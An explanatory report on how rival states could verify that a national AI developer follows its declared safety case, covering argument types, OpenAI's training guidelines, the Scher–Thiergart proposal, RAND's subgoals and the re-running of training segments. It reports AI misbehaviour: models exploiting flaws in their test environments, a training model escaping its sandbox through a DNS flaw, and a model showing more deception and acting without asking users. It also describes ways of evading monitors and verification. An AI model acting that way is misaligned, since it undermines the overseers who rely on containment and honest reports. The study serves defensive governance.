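# Verifying that a national AI developer follows its declared safety case

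## What a safety case declares and what it means to check it

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a given AI system in a given use is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries wrote safety cases long before anyone proposed them for AI. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, the usual reader would be the developer's own management or a regulator. But a government that receives a rival state's safety case will want to know whether the rival really runs its project as the case describes.

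Definitions of a safety case differ more in wording than in substance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The definition used by AISI, the British government's institute for testing AI models, also covers training, so a safety case can apply before anyone uses the model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk.

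Suppose a company wants its engineers to use a new model for writing software. It claims that this use will not lead to a catastrophe. Its argument ties the claim to things people can observe, for example that the model cannot do most of what an attacker would need, and that monitors would catch it if it tried the rest. As evidence, the company offers test scores and a record of how often its monitors noticed misbehaviour that testers had planted. The safety case also states the conditions of use, which are easy to overlook but matter a great deal for verification: this version of the model, these engineers, monitors on, and no internet access. If somebody connects the model to the internet next month, the argument will no longer cover what the company is doing, even though the test scores will still be accurate.

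Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published sketches of safety cases and estimated that a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages. Its researchers thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible. They aimed instead for an argument clear enough to check, ideally one that bounds the probability of catastrophe.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts safety case arguments into four kinds. An inability argument holds that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. A control argument accepts that the system might be able to, and relies on measures around it, such as monitors and isolation, to stop it. A trustworthiness argument holds that the system would behave well even with the ability and opportunity to do otherwise. In a deference argument, which belongs to a later stage of the technology, the developer accepts the judgement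 of AI advisers because it has good reason to think them more reliable than itself.

These kinds of argument place very different demands on a verifier, the rival state or international body that does the checking. An inability argument rests mostly on tests of one version of a model, and a sound result stands until the model changes or someone finds a better way to draw out its abilities. A control argument has to hold the whole time the model is running. AISI once wrote that existing models lacked the abilities behind risks such as irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough. That reasoning is becoming harder to rely on, at least in cybersecurity. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that by August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold in the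 company's own risk framework.

### What a developer declares today

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* is a recent example of what a developer is prepared to declare. OpenAI published it on 28 September 2026, two months after its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation in place before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and a scoring program called a grader rewards successful attempts. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

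Under the technical guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI would have both people and AI agents review the training data. It would also penalise models that exploit flaws in their test environments and track whether models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that block progress. To test containment, OpenAI would use saved versions of the models in training to attack its own sandboxes, the sealed software environments in which models work, and would close any gaps it found. It would keep transcripts of what agents did in write-once storage, where nobody can edit them. A live monitor would check for misaligned actions, and a priority alert would page a person on call and could pause the run automatically.

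*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 in the Chinese financial press, describes the operational procedure in more detail. Another member of the team writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the case and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the contents of the case hold. If new information might invalidate the case, such as the discovery of a security hole, the developer follows a prepared plan to halt every affected run.

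These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by 18 November OpenAI had also introduced safety cases and a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before it reaches outside customers. All of this information comes from OpenAI itself.

A rival state would find some of the guidelines easier to check than others. The rule that an unanswered alert pauses the run leaves records of when the alert was sent, whether anyone acknowledged it, and whether the run stopped. OpenAI also asks for monitors with "high recall", meaning that they miss few real cases, but this leaves no comparable record until someone sets a required recall rate and specifies the test for measuring it. Much of the operational part also depends on people inside the company who are willing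 to object. In a state's own project, the author of the dissent report and the official with the veto answer to the same government as the training team. A rival could perhaps confirm that a dissent report exists and when someone wrote it, but a mild report should not reassure the rival much.

### Adherence and adequacy

Adherence means that the developer does what it declared in its safety case. Adequacy means that following the case would keep the risk low. A developer can run every declared test and still miss a dangerous ability that the tests don't cover, or it can write an excellent case and then run the declared monitors only part of the time.

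Doubts about whether safety cases are adequate are common, and some are fundamental. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called OpenAI's guidelines a good list to aspire to and far ahead of existing practice, but did not believe that carrying out all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Barnett and Scher (2025) go further in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, arguing that the field has little or no understanding of how these systems work and no robust way to steer them. On that view, a state could follow its safety case exactly and still lose control of its systems. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggested that an ideal agreement might include international approval of safety cases. They found this hard to discuss while AI safety was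 so poorly understood, and mostly used limits on training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) as a stand-in.

Checking adherence is useful even before governments agree on what counts as an adequate safety case, although there is a real risk that a clean report from inspectors will give a weak case more credit than it deserves. Such an agreement would be of little use if nobody could tell whether the agreed case described the actual project. Adherence is also largely a question of fact, so two governments that disagree completely about how dangerous AI is can still look at the same log and agree that a test took place on 3 March.

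Checking whether a developer follows its safety case cannot be fully separated from judging whether the case is adequate. For example, OpenAI has a rule that work stops when a new finding might invalidate the case. To check whether a developer followed this rule, a verifier has to judge whether a finding was serious enough to undermine the argument, which is a judgement about adequacy. A careful drafter would replace the rule with named triggers as far as possible, although these would miss any trigger that nobody thought of.

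### Why a developer might depart from its own case

Safeguards require money and time. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI extended its monitoring to more of the activity in which models use tools. Help Net Security reports the company's estimate that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute (the chip time used to run models) being monitored. Tightening security in research environments also required substantial engineering work and caused delays, and OpenAI acknowledges that its requirements slow releases. A developer racing a foreign rival would have a strong incentive to avoid such delays, and outsiders would have no obvious way to notice if it monitored only half of the sessions it had promised to monitor.

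Sometimes a promised safety measure is hard to build. In August 2026, a significant number of OpenAI's workloads (particular jobs on AI chips) stayed on hold because their environments did not yet meet the new security standard. A team in that position can wait. If it instead starts the run and plans to add the safeguards later, it breaks the safety case, even if everyone involved means well.

A model may also be very valuable for uses that its safety case does not cover. OpenAI gave up its planned release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed more deception than in the previous model and a tendency to push ahead with tasks without asking the user, according to thezvi's account of reporting in the *Wall Street Journal*. If a government had a model declared for internal research only, its own armed forces and intelligence services would be eager to use it. Barnett and Scher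 expect governments to become more involved in AI as it gains military and economic importance. A state's temptation to use a model outside its safety case is as much strategic as commercial. Scher and Thiergart see a substantial risk of defection from any agreement because some parties may perceive an advantage in breaking it.

A developer can be wrong about its safeguards without any motive to deceive. On 20 September 2026, a model in training gained limited access to the internet, even though OpenAI believed it had isolated the model. The model exploited a flaw in the configuration of the company's DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

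An error of this sort and a deliberate breach can look alike to an outsider at first, because in both cases traffic leaves a network that should be silent. The developer's response helps tell them apart, since a developer that made a mistake can usually hand over its logs, even if they are embarrassing, while one that is cheating has to falsify them or refuse. Scher and Thiergart design for deliberate breaches and assume a well-resourced state that is trying to defeat the checks. A mechanism that reliably catches configuration errors may fail to catch such a state.

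### Who counts as a national AI developer

A national AI developer is an AI project that a state runs or directs, or a company for whose conduct a state is accountable to other states. Scher and Thiergart have in mind projects with heavy state involvement. They suggest reading their work as an answer to how the US and Chinese governments could verify each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement.

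A state-run frontier project was still hypothetical in May 2025, when Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, listed a "US National Project" as one of four possible futures. In it, the American government races to develop advanced AI and to establish unilateral control over its development worldwide. They judged the world at the time closer to "Light-Touch", another of the four, in which private companies develop AI under limited regulation, but they did not expect that arrangement to last. The safety-case documents of autumn 2026 still came from a company, OpenAI, setting rules for itself, though evidence of this kind would not reveal a secret government programme. For publicly known developers, the part of the definition about companies applies, so if the United States signed an agreement on safety cases, it would be accountable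 for OpenAI.

State involvement makes verification harder. A company that wants to deceive an inspector has to worry that its employees, its electricity supplier or the police will expose it, but a government may be able to instruct all three.

### Models, commitments and levels of information

Training is the process that sets a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. A program repeatedly feeds data through the model, measures how far the output falls short of what the developer wants and adjusts the weights slightly. It runs on thousands of AI chips (processors built for this work, such as data-centre GPUs) and periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. A long training run leaves a series of checkpoints, each a working model whose behaviour may differ a little from the previous one's. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs.

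Anyone with the model's weights can run it on other hardware without the safeguards the developer has put around it. Developers therefore guard the weights closely, and a verifier cannot simply ask for a copy.

A commitment solves part of this problem. It is a short digital fingerprint, or hash, that the developer hands over now so that the verifier can later check whether a record has changed. To commit to a file *m*, the developer picks a random number *r* and computes *c* = *H*(*r*, *m*), where *H* is a public function that turns a file of any size into a short string, often of 256 bits. The developer gives *c* to the verifier and keeps *m* and *r*. Months later, it gives *m* and *r* to an inspector, or to a machine that both sides trust, to compute the hash again. If anyone has altered even one weight, the new string will not match *c*, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a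 different file that gives the same *c*. Without the random number, a verifier that suspected the developer had used a particular public dataset could test that guess by hashing the dataset and looking for a match. The developer can also hash a log page by page and commit to the list of page hashes, which allows it to reveal one page without revealing the others.

When a developer commits to a log by giving the verifier its hash, it has to fix the log's contents before it knows which part the inspector will ask for. If the log was already false, the verifier holds the hash of a false log. Write-once storage, which OpenAI recommends for agent transcripts, is weaker between states, because a government that controls the building can replace the whole storage system unnoticed unless a rival already holds the hash.

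Checks also differ in how much of the developer's work they expose. Chip-level information covers what an observer can learn about the hardware without reading programs or data, such as the number of chips, their location, their power use and the volume of traffic. Workload-level information covers the inputs and outputs of particular jobs, recorded in enough detail to identify a job or repeat it. Code-level information covers the source code, configuration, training data and weights. For example, a power meter can show that a data centre was busy on Tuesday afternoon. The prompts and answers from that afternoon would show what it was doing, and someone with the code and weights could reproduce the whole system.

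A developer will grow more reluctant accordingly. But the level describes what a check has to examine, which can be more than any foreign official gets to read. A sealed machine might process the code and print only a yes or a no. Whether two rival states could both trust such a machine is one of the harder problems in the field.

### An invented project with six claims

A hypothetical state project has 100,000 AI chips in two data centres, where it has trained a frontier model. It gives a rival state a safety case for letting the project's own researchers use the model. The safety case combines an inability argument, that the model did badly on tests of certain dangerous abilities, with a control argument, that safeguards and isolation cover what the tests may have missed. The safety case describes the real project only if six claims are true.

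1. The project trained the model with the declared code and data, without the excluded datasets.
2. It ran the declared tests on the named checkpoint, and the tests gave the stated results.
3. It uses only that checkpoint, and only for internal research.
4. Every output passes the declared safeguards.
5. The weights stay in the two data centres, and tests run cut off from the internet.
6. No other frontier training takes place.

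The datasets excluded in claim 1 might be laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses. If the model was trained on them, part of the reason to believe it is incapable is gone, even if the tests don't show any effect. Cheating on claim 2 could be as simple as testing a weaker checkpoint and reporting its scores under the name of the stronger one.

Training and testing are over by the time the rival reads the safety case, so the rival has to rely on records or repeat some of the work. The limits on use, the safeguards and the isolation have to hold for as long as anyone runs the model, and an inspection in March is poor evidence of what happens in June. Claim 4 also takes a lot of compute to honour. If inference occupied 40,000 of the chips, monitoring on the scale OpenAI estimated would take the equivalent of another 8,000, which the project could secretly use for other work instead.

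When one claim in a safety case fails, others can fail with it. Test results for the named checkpoint mean little if the researchers are now using a checkpoint from three weeks later. Safeguards on every output in two data centres don't cover a copy of the weights in a third. Further training on the same chips could produce a model that hasn't been tested.

Several of the claims resemble OpenAI's declarations that it reviews its training data and considers training frontier models without live internet access the responsible approach. Claim 6 comes from the rivalry between states. A company's safety case covers one system, but a rival government also cares what else the chips are doing, so Scher and Thiergart make the absence of large training runs on known chips one of their three main verification goals. In thirty days, 100,000 chips supply 72 million chip-hours, and the project would have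 to account for enough of them to rule out a second frontier run. Even a perfect account would leave out any chips the project had never declared.

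## A proposal for verifying safety cases between states

In a short appendix to their November 2024 study, Scher and Thiergart ask what it would take to verify that all frontier AI development follows a safety case. They go through the checks in roughly the order a project would meet them. Hardly any of the technology was ready when they wrote, so they outline a system and judge whether it could work.

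### Submission and approval

The developer first submits its safety case, which sets out how it will train, test and control the model. Scher and Thiergart expect this to include the model's architecture (the layout of its network), the training datasets, the tests to run during training, the intended uses, and the classifiers, which are smaller programs that will screen the model's outputs by labelling each one as acceptable or not. Each case covers one kind of use, so a developer that wanted to use a model for its own AI research and also sell access to the public would submit two.

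An international body then approves or rejects the case. The developer is supposed to make its case before development starts. At that point it can present a training plan but not test results for the finished model, so the body would probably have to give approval at least twice, once for the plan and once for the results. The hypothetical project with six claims approached its rival only after training, when a body could still forbid the model's use but could no longer prevent its creation.

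Scher and Thiergart leave open who would sit on the body, how it would vote and what standard it would apply. Other proposals answer some of these questions. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a coalition of states would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. Rival states can agree on these thresholds without agreeing about anyone's safety argument. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would have government AI safety institutes set the compute threshold. The institutes or other public bodies would then evaluate models above it during development, with some access to the models' internals.

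*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) comes closer to reviewing the case itself. Government bodies or accredited third parties would check that a submitted case is complete and consistent, and a registry would store the validated version. But a complete and consistent case can still be wrong. According to the forum post *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, the field has no agreement on when a safety case is adequate. An approving body made up of rivals would vote without a settled standard, and a member could reject a sound case to slow a competitor.

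The verifier compares the real project with the safety case that the body approved, so the safety case should name details that an inspector can look for, such as the version of a classifier and the score above which an output is blocked. The body could also ask for hashes of the code, the list of datasets and the classifier as they stand on the day of approval.

### Checking the declared project

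For training, Scher and Thiergart rely on re-running a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the recorded result. The developer records the training data, settings and checkpoints, and a data centre that both states trust repeats short stretches of the run. That data centre could in principle report only whether the stretches matched. Both states would need great confidence in it, because in some of the futures Scher and Thiergart consider, a model's code and weights are as secret as the location of nuclear weapons.

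The verifier could also re-run the declared tests to check them. Alternatively, the tests could run in an enclave, a sealed part of a processor that signs a statement of which program it is running. The verifier could then compare hashes to check whether the tested weights match both the weights produced by training and those now in use.

A safety case also draws on experiments besides the final tests. For example, the project might report that its researchers planted 500 harmful actions and its monitor caught 480. Scher and Thiergart suggest either re-running such experiments or keeping a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The log seems more important, because if the project ran the trial ten times and reported only the best result, re-running that trial would confirm the result, while a log of every trial would reveal the other nine. But the log is complete only if the project can't run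 trials on unmonitored chips.

To check the safeguards, the verifier has to know about every running copy of the model and confirm that each runs with the declared oversight. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising approach is to confine the weights to a few guarded sites and watch those sites closely. Besides keeping outsiders from stealing the model, as ordinary security does, the guards have to stop its owner from taking a copy, and the owner is a state that controls the building. Scher and Thiergart think this may require states to work together on security. Even inside a guarded site, they expect verifying that classifiers run properly to be hard, although a trusted data centre could re-run a sample of the classifiers' decisions.

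Finally, the verifier has to rule out frontier development that follows no safety case at all. It adds up the available chip time, subtracts the workloads it has verified, and checks whether the remainder is large enough for a violation. If the verifier accounts for 95% of the hypothetical project's 72 million chip-hours a month, 3.6 million remain, equivalent to 5,000 chips running all month. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, those 5,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about six days, but a run 500 times larger would take them about eight years. Whether accounting for 95% of chip time is enough therefore depends on the size of the run the agreement needs to rule out.

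The subtraction is also difficult because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared as 10²⁵ operations that takes 1.5 × 10²⁵. A state could claim repeated calculations that it never performed and use the computing time for something else.

### Inspectors where the technology is missing

Existing chips may be too easy for a capable state to tamper with. If so, neither re-running nor enclaves would be reliable, and Scher and Thiergart would have international inspectors read the code instead. Throughout their study, a state that wants verification before the technology is ready has to grant more access.

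This fallback needs little research, but it has weaknesses that the authors acknowledge. Inspectors may not be sure that the code on the screen is the code on the chips, and they may take secrets home. To reduce the risk of leaks, the authors suggest neutral inspectors, or inspectors who live on site and have limited contact with their own governments. Inspectors can also learn from the code what a training program would do, but they need records to find out whether the project has already run it.

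The larger difficulty is that a state may refuse. Scher and Thiergart assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but shared by the major powers. Without that, the fallback mostly replaces the unsolved technical problem with the political problem of getting states to agree, which is also unsolved.

They conclude that the approach would likely succeed in verifying that developers follow a safety case if the right technologies were developed. That conclusion depends heavily on the condition. They had no prototype of the whole system and had not measured how often it would catch cheating, and they expect the mechanisms to fail against superintelligent AI. The plan also needs several uncertain steps to all work. If five steps each had an independent 80% chance of working, all five would work only about a third of the time. Inspectors improve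 those odds because they can stand in for a step that fails.

### Where the plan could fail

The steps depend on one another. The verifier would use the mutually trusted data centre for the training run and probably for the tests, the experiments and the classifier decisions, and would use the results in accounting for chip time. If secrets leaked from that data centre, or one state believed they had, most of the plan would stop at once. The checks on safeguards depend on confining the weights, which has to begin early because guards could not secure a copy the state had made before they arrived. The accounting depends on a reliable list of chips, which the verifier has to compile before anything else.

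Scher and Thiergart say that ruling out other development becomes considerably harder if frontier work stops needing much compute. The rest of the plan would be less affected. A verifier could still re-run the declared training, and smaller runs would be easier to repeat. But the verifier could no longer use chip time to show that no second project exists, and confining the weights would matter even more if a stolen copy could run on a few machines. Scher and Thiergart would then rely on whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence services and the tracking of specialists, without much confidence that these would be enough.

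A state could cause trouble with a less extreme change, such as splitting a run that needs 100,000 chips among twenty sites with 5,000 each. Scher and Thiergart calculate that each site would draw about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes, which is probably too little to reveal it. Even if splitting the run raised its cost by 30%, a determined state could afford it.

Their plan also assumes that governance still centres on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data. Reinforcement learning, the subject of OpenAI's guidelines, usually comes later, and to an outside observer it can look like ordinary use of the model.

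One response is to restrict the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), on which Scher also worked, considers how a verification authority could check such limits. The limits could cover work that endangers verification, such as methods for decentralised training. This would address the problem earlier, but ideas are much easier to hide than data centres.

The plan's checks would not expose a weak safety case, because they test only whether the developer follows it. Scher and Thiergart accept this and treat the quality of safety cases as separate work.

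### Four subgoals

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, offer a more systematic way to look for gaps. Most of the authors work at RAND, an American research organisation, and they drew on published research and 18 interviews with experts. Their working paper of July 2025 covers rules on the models, data and code of large-scale AI, by which they mean work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. They started from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, and arrived at four subgoals:

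- **1.A:** The declared uses of compute are accurate. The project really did the training and inference it reported.
- **1.B:** The declared uses have the required properties. For example, the model passes the agreed tests and the training data contain nothing forbidden.
- **2.A:** Declared clusters, meaning groups of chips that work together, have no large hidden uses.
- **2.B:** There are no large hidden clusters.

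The four subgoals are meant to cover every case. If a state declares a large use of chips, the declaration may be false, or it may be true and describe something forbidden. If the state doesn't declare the use, the chips may be in a cluster the verifier knows about or in one it doesn't. When all four subgoals hold, a large violation should be possible only through small ones that add up.

The six claims of the hypothetical project fit into this framework, but not perfectly.

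| Claim | Subgoals it relies on | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declared code and data, without the excluded datasets | 1.A for the training record, 1.B for the contents of the data | A small excluded dataset slips in |
| 2. Declared tests on the named checkpoint, with the stated results | 1.A for the identity of the checkpoint, 1.B for the results | The project ran other tests and left them out |
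| 3. Only that checkpoint, only for internal research | 1.A and 1.B for declared use, 2.A and 2.B for hidden use | A few chips serve another user |
| 4. Every output passes the safeguards | 1.A and 1.B for declared outputs, 2.A and 2.B for the rest | A small number of outputs bypass the safeguards |
| 5. Weights stay in place, and tests run offline | 2.B, but only if a copy runs on a large hidden cluster | Someone copies the weights, or a test reaches the internet |
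| 6. No other frontier training | 2.A and 2.B | Frontier training needs few chips |

Most of the remaining problems come from words such as "only", "every" and "without" in the claims. Baker and colleagues say their methods should work for a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily for a rule about all of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with little compute. Claim 1 is a rule of the stricter kind, since the excluded virus protocols might be a tiny part of a training set. Claim 4 has the same problem, since a few dozen chips could produce a large number of outputs without safeguards.

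Claim 5 fits the framework worst because Baker and colleagues don't promise to verify an AI company's general cybersecurity, though they think some of their methods could help. A safety case can therefore be harder to verify than the rules they designed the framework for. Its drafters could make verification easier by allowing small exceptions, but only where the safety argument would still hold.

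Subgoal 1.B also brings back the problem of weak cases, because drafters who want every claim to be verifiable will tend to choose claims that are easy to check. A rival wants to know that the model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, but it is much easier to check that the model scores below 20% on a given test. Baker and colleagues warn that technical rules of this sort may not capture the goal behind them.

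### The weakest subgoal and the six layers

A state that wants to cheat needs only one way to do it, and will presumably choose the one where it is least likely to be caught. Baker and colleagues conclude that the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the lowest of the chances at the four subgoals:

*P* ≈ min(*p*₁.ₐ, *p*₁.ᵦ, *p*₂.ₐ, *p*₂.ᵦ), where the four terms stand for subgoals 1.A, 1.B, 2.A and 2.B in that order.

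Suppose a verifier would catch 90% of violations at 1.A and 1.B, 80% at 2.A, and 30% at 2.B. A cheating state would choose 2.B and build a hidden cluster, so the chance of catching it would be 30%. Better re-running might raise the figure for 1.A to 99%, but the chance of catching the state would stay at 30% because it would still build the hidden cluster. A second, independent method that also finds 30% of hidden clusters would raise that chance to 51%.

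This limit applies to the safety case as a whole, which needs all six claims to hold. A single claim can be verified more reliably. Claim 2 relies on 1.A and 1.B, so with these numbers the verifier would catch a false test result 90% of the time even if it were bad at finding hidden clusters. A rival could learn a good deal about the declared tests and still be unsure whether another project exists.

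Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification to strengthen each subgoal. The technical layers are security features built into AI chips, devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters combined with re-running computations. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. Each layer contains a method for every subgoal, so a full version of any one could in principle verify compliance alone. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially, whereas whistleblower programmes and interviews need relatively little preparation.

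The layers that rely on people work better when AI projects are large, because any contributor might reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But a state could give the forbidden work to a small, closely watched group, and automation may reduce the number of people needed. This secrecy would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence together, so it would be too optimistic to count them as three independent chances of detection.

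The rule of the weakest subgoal is an approximation, because a state could combine a small hidden use of known chips with a small hidden cluster, neither large enough to count as a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for this, for instance by halving the threshold at each subgoal. The least detectable violation may also be impractical because it is too expensive or involves too many people. A state could hide a data centre from satellites by building it underwater, but few companies have experience of such work, and hiring one would mean more people knew about the project.

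## Re-running samples of the declared training

The hypothetical project's first claim is that it trained its model with the declared code and data, and without the excluded datasets. A rival could check this by training the model again and comparing the weights, but that would cost as much as the original run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a large language model of the time, proposes repeating only some short stretches of the run.

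### The protocol

Shavit started from proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues designed in 2021 to settle who owns a model. The owner proves they trained the model by producing its intermediate checkpoints, which someone who copied only the finished weights normally can't do. A state is a harder opponent than a thief because it knows the true history of its model and may be willing to spend more than the training cost on inventing a false one.

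For the hypothetical project, the protocol would work like this:

1. Before training, the project commits to its code, its settings, its data in the order of use, and its random seeds, the numbers from which a program generates its "random" choices.
2. During training, it saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and commits to each one. The checkpoint has to include the optimiser state, a set of running averages that many training programs use to decide the next adjustment.
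3. Once the commitments are in, the verifier picks segments at random. A segment is the stretch of training between two successive checkpoints.
4. The project brings the starting checkpoint and the data for each chosen segment to a secure room that both sides trust. A machine there checks them against the hashes, repeats the training and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

If the project knew the chosen segments in advance, it could follow the declared training in those segments and depart from it in the others. *SciCheck* (2026), a recent version of the protocol, therefore picks the segments using a number nobody can know beforehand, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger.

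Storing the checkpoints is a practical problem. Shavit expected that a single checkpoint might take terabytes, so a run with 100,000 of them could fill 100 petabytes or more. In *SciCheck*, the developer commits to its checkpoints at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data), learns which segments the verifier has drawn, and deletes the others. Large language models are often trained on their data only about once, so for them the two sides would have to repeat this more often, perhaps daily. The verifier also can't go back to a deleted segment if it becomes suspicious later.

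The hypothetical project has a further difficulty because it approached its rival after training. Unless it handed over hashes during the run, it is committing to a training history that it has had months to rewrite.

### How many segments to repeat

Let *f* be the share of segments in which the project departed from its declaration badly enough for a repeat to expose it. If the verifier repeats *n* random segments, its chance of hitting at least one bad segment is

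*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With *f* = 1% and *n* = 300, *P* is about 95%. With *f* = 0.1%, the verifier needs about 3,000 samples to reach the same *P*. The costs for a run of 100,000 segments are as follows.

| Bad segments | Samples for a 95% chance | Share of the run's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | about 300 | 0.3% |
| 100 (0.1%) | about 3,000 | 3% |
| 10 (0.01%) | about 26,000 | 26% |
| 1 (0.001%) | 95,000 | 95% |

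The formula allows the verifier to draw the same segment twice, but the table assumes it never does. This makes little difference in the top two rows, but it lowers the third figure from about 30,000 and the last from about 300,000.

The top row is feasible. If the project trained for 90 days on all its 100,000 chips, each segment lasted about 78 seconds, and a room with 1,000 similar chips could repeat 300 segments in 27 days if it ran as efficiently as the original cluster. Shavit thought developers would comply with a 1% overhead much more easily than with a 20% one, which suggests that the lower half of the table is politically infeasible even for a verifier that could pay for it.

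The obvious thing to hide in such a run is a short final stage of training. Suppose the project trained as declared for 99,980 segments, then spent the last 20 on laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses. A random sample of 300 segments would have about a 6% chance of including any of those 20, and raising that to 95% would mean repeating about 14% of the run. Repeating the last 20 segments means repeating only 0.02% of it. The verifier should therefore always repeat the end of the run, up to the finished weights, and use random samples for the rest. The end also matters because models remember best what they learned last. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) found that language models' memory of a text was strongest just after training on it and then faded.

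The verifier also needs a fixed check at the start of training, to confirm that the initial weights come from the declared random seed. This check takes very little compute. Without it, the project could start from a model that it had already trained on something else, and every later segment would still pass.

### Records that a random sample would miss

A project could also join the records of two training runs, for example by reporting the first half of a compliant run followed by the second half of a run that began on forbidden data. Every segment would be genuine except the one where the two records meet. Baker and colleagues point out that random sampling will rarely select that segment, and they favour tests that take little compute and cover every segment.

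Choi and colleagues had developed tests of this kind. Their starting point was that a model briefly overfits to whatever it has just seen. They measured this for a piece of text *d* and a checkpoint *W* as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out text − loss on *d*

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. For honest records, *M* was highest on average at the checkpoint saved immediately after the model trained on *d*. The main experiments used GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights). The researchers trained it on 8.8 billion tokens, or pieces of words, and saved 18 checkpoints. They found the same pattern in published checkpoints of the Pythia models, and found it clearer in the version with a billion parameters than in the one with 70 million.

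When the researchers joined two training runs together, the model's memory of earlier text ended abruptly where the runs met, and the weights changed unusually sharply there. A developer can disguise the jump in the weights by inserting invented checkpoints between the runs, but these failed the memory test because no training had produced them. The researchers estimated that testing 1% of the data in every segment would add 1.3% to the cost of training. That is more than the 300 random repeats would cost, but it covers every segment.

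They also wanted to prevent the project from designing a false dataset that would lead to the real weights. Such forgeries depend on choosing the starting weights, or on arranging the data so that each step pushes the model in the desired direction. Choi and colleagues take both choices away by computing the random seed from the data:

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*ₐ) ∘ *r*)

Here *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the items of the dataset, *H* is a public hash function, ∘ joins strings, and *r* is a short number the developer picks so it can run several experiments. The seed *s* fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter in one document produces an entirely different order, so the project cannot tailor the documents to an order it doesn't yet know. A project that trained before anybody asked for such a seed can't use this defence afterwards.

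The method is weakest at detecting added data, the main concern of claim 1. A verifier can't test whether the model has memorized a document that the verifier has never seen. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues secretly added data to a single segment, either 50% more of the same kind of web text or 5% of computer code. The memory test did not detect either addition. Re-running the segment did, and an unusually large change in the weights showed which segment to re-run. But the researchers acknowledge that a modest amount of data added within a few segments would go undetected.

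Suppose the hypothetical project trained on 10 trillion tokens, or 100 million in each of the 100,000 segments, and the virus protocols come to 10 million tokens. If the project adds them all to one segment, that segment grows by 10%. Repeating that segment would probably expose the addition, but 300 random samples have only a 0.3% chance of including it, so the verifier would have to rely on noticing the change in the weights. If the project instead spreads the protocols evenly, each segment gains 100 tokens, or one part in a million, which would very likely be indistinguishable from the ordinary differences between honest repeats. Re-running can therefore give good evidence that the project used no large undeclared dataset, but it can't rule out a small one.

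The declared training program can itself be fake. Baker and colleagues describe one that only overwrites the weights with numbers hidden in its data, and re-running it would produce a perfect match. A person or an AI model therefore has to inspect the code and confirm that it has the normal structure of training, in which each adjustment follows from the model's errors on the data. Baker and colleagues also suggest further constraints, such as checking whether performance improved along the curve that models of this size usually follow, but it is unclear which set of constraints would rule out every forgery. Shavit expected verifiers to keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, so that a forger could never be sure of having prepared for all of them.

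### Why honest repeats differ

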